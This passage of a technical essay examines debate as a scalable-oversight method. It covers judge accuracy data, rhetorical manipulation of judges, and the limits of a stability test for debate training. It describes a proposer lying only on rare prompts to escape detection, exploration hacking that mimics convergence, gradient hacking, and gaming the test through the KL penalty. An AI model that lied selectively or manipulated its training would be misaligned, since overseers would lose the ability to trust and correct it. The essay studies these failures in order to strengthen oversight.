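*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports q before and after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The model judges in the table were not given a false belief.

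| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Honesty's advantage after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +15 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +81 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +58 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −5 points |

Rewards based on people's first impressions would have favoured false answers by 17 points, but rewards based on their judgments after the debate would have favoured true ones. With Gemma, the smallest of these judges, debate moved the rewards from favouring true answers to favouring false ones by 5 points. That difference is not distinguishable from zero with around 200 debates, but even a difference of zero would give a debater no reason to be honest. The advantage for true answers also fell with Claude Sonnet 4, though this could be chance (p = 0.068).

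Accuracy also depends on how judges combine their verdicts. When people's votes counted in proportion to their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, primed with true or false beliefs, had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time.

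These debaters were not trained to win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of one side deliberately using rhetorical tricks. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one side argued that the culprit was guilty and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone.

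On these figures, honesty helped the first speaker very little. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side went first and 41% when it went second. A first speaker therefore won 63% of the time when truthful and 59% when not, an advantage of only 4 points, with a margin of error of about 10. If only false cases used tricks, a gain of 8.6 points from them would be more than enough to make lying win more often. If true and false cases used tricks equally, and the tricks worked equally well for both, honesty would keep its small advantage.

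A model of debate training shouldn't use these numbers directly. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories might explain part of the order effect. The researchers also kept only debates whose tricks had swayed at least one of six language models, and they told the debaters which tricks to use, so the study doesn't show that debaters would discover them through training.

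Perhaps most importantly, the other side's speeches were left unchanged when a trick was added, so the opponent never had a chance to expose it. Exposing the trick might have helped, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

If the payoffs favour dishonesty, the remedy is a better judge or protocol, since improving convergence would only bring the debaters closer to the wrong equilibrium. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the judge separately from training. In domains with checkable answers, it tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than a single adviser or the answer alone would, and it describes this as a narrower prerequisite for the full safety case.

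*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for judges that are sometimes systematically wrong. The critic may choose a fraction ε of queries and rewrite the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only if it has an argument that survives any such set of errors. Irving says the outcome is less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, as they do in any real run.

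### What a local result leaves out

Even if the payoffs favour honesty, eigenvalues don't show how large a disturbance the run can recover from. Suppose a weight x moves at the rate −x + x³/r². The eigenvalue at x = 0 is −1 whatever r is, but the weight returns to 0 only if it starts less than r away. If r is 0.01, ordinary sampling noise might push it out of that range. An engineer could get some idea of r by disturbing a checkpoint by increasing amounts, but only in the directions they try.

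The stability test can also miss rare behaviour. If a change of weights affects only one prompt in a million, its effects on V and all V's derivatives are scaled down by a factor of a million. A proposer could lie on those prompts and be honest on all others without visibly affecting the test. The 1 − 5ε guarantee has a similar limitation because it is an average over questions. AISI's alignment team notes that learning theory usually treats failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that chooses where to fail. Buhl and colleagues respond by restricting their argument to settings where a small number of failures can't do much damage.

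New prompts during deployment change D(q), which changes the game. Buhl and colleagues address this by continuing debate training on the agent's actual work, and measuring stability could be more useful at that stage than during the original run. As with a drifting judge, the damping rate at a strict local Nash equilibrium limits how far the debaters lag behind a moving rest point, so an estimate of that rate would indicate how much training the deployed agent needs to keep up with changing work. The engineer would still have to convert a distance in policy into an error rate, and a sudden change of task could move the rest point too far for this limit to apply.

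The test also assumes that the model doesn't interfere with its own training. Suppose a hidden strategy would win 30 percentage points more often than the current one, but the model uses it only once in a million answers. The second derivative of V with respect to the log-odds of using it is about +3 × 10⁻⁷. Because this is positive, the point isn't a local equilibrium, and an exact measurement would reveal that. But Granziol and Juarev estimate an error of around 10⁻⁵ for their products even in 32-bit arithmetic, so in practice this kind of interference, called exploration hacking, would look like convergence.

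Gradient hacking, where a model uses knowledge of its loss landscape to manipulate training, would be even harder to detect. Buhl and colleagues assume that their agent isn't capable enough to do it. One of AISI's open questions is how a model's awareness of being trained might change the dynamics of debate.

### Using the test to reject claims of convergence

A local test can still refute a claim that a safety argument needs. If small disturbances keep growing, the run is not at a locally stable point. If a fresh critic easily beats the proposer, the debaters are not at an equilibrium. A local test can also reveal a risk of drift before the win rate is affected. For example, in the honest-or-lie game with a critic that can recognise lies, a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the critic's readiness to attack lies would give the engineer a reason to monitor that readiness before it falls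 below the level that deters lying.

A pass is much less informative than a failure. Suppose an engineer starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and that the test passes 95% of settled runs and 30% of unsettled ones, the latter because slow cycles are hard to detect. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| State of the run | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
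|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and honest | 40% | 55% | 6% |
| Settled and dishonest | 20% | 28% | 3% |
| Not settled | 40% | 17% | 90% |

Failing the stability test nearly rules out convergence. Passing it makes an honest equilibrium more likely, but raises the probability of a dishonest one by the same factor, because both kinds pass equally often. An honest equilibrium therefore remains twice as likely as a dishonest one whatever the result.

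The argument against using the test at all is that people would treat a pass as evidence of honesty. "Stable" sounds reassuring, and it is easy to misread because it has several meanings in this literature. If a pass counted in favour of deployment, engineers might also be tempted to make the test easier by increasing the KL penalty. A heavy penalty speeds up recovery even when it makes the proposer lie more often.

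This is a good reason not to accept a pass by itself, but the test is still worth keeping because it can expose a false claim of convergence. Anyone who cites a pass in a safety argument should therefore report the KL penalty used, along with honesty's advantage at the same checkpoint, measured on questions with known answers. If that advantage is negative, a pass weakens the case for deployment, because it suggests that further training would keep the proposer dishonest.
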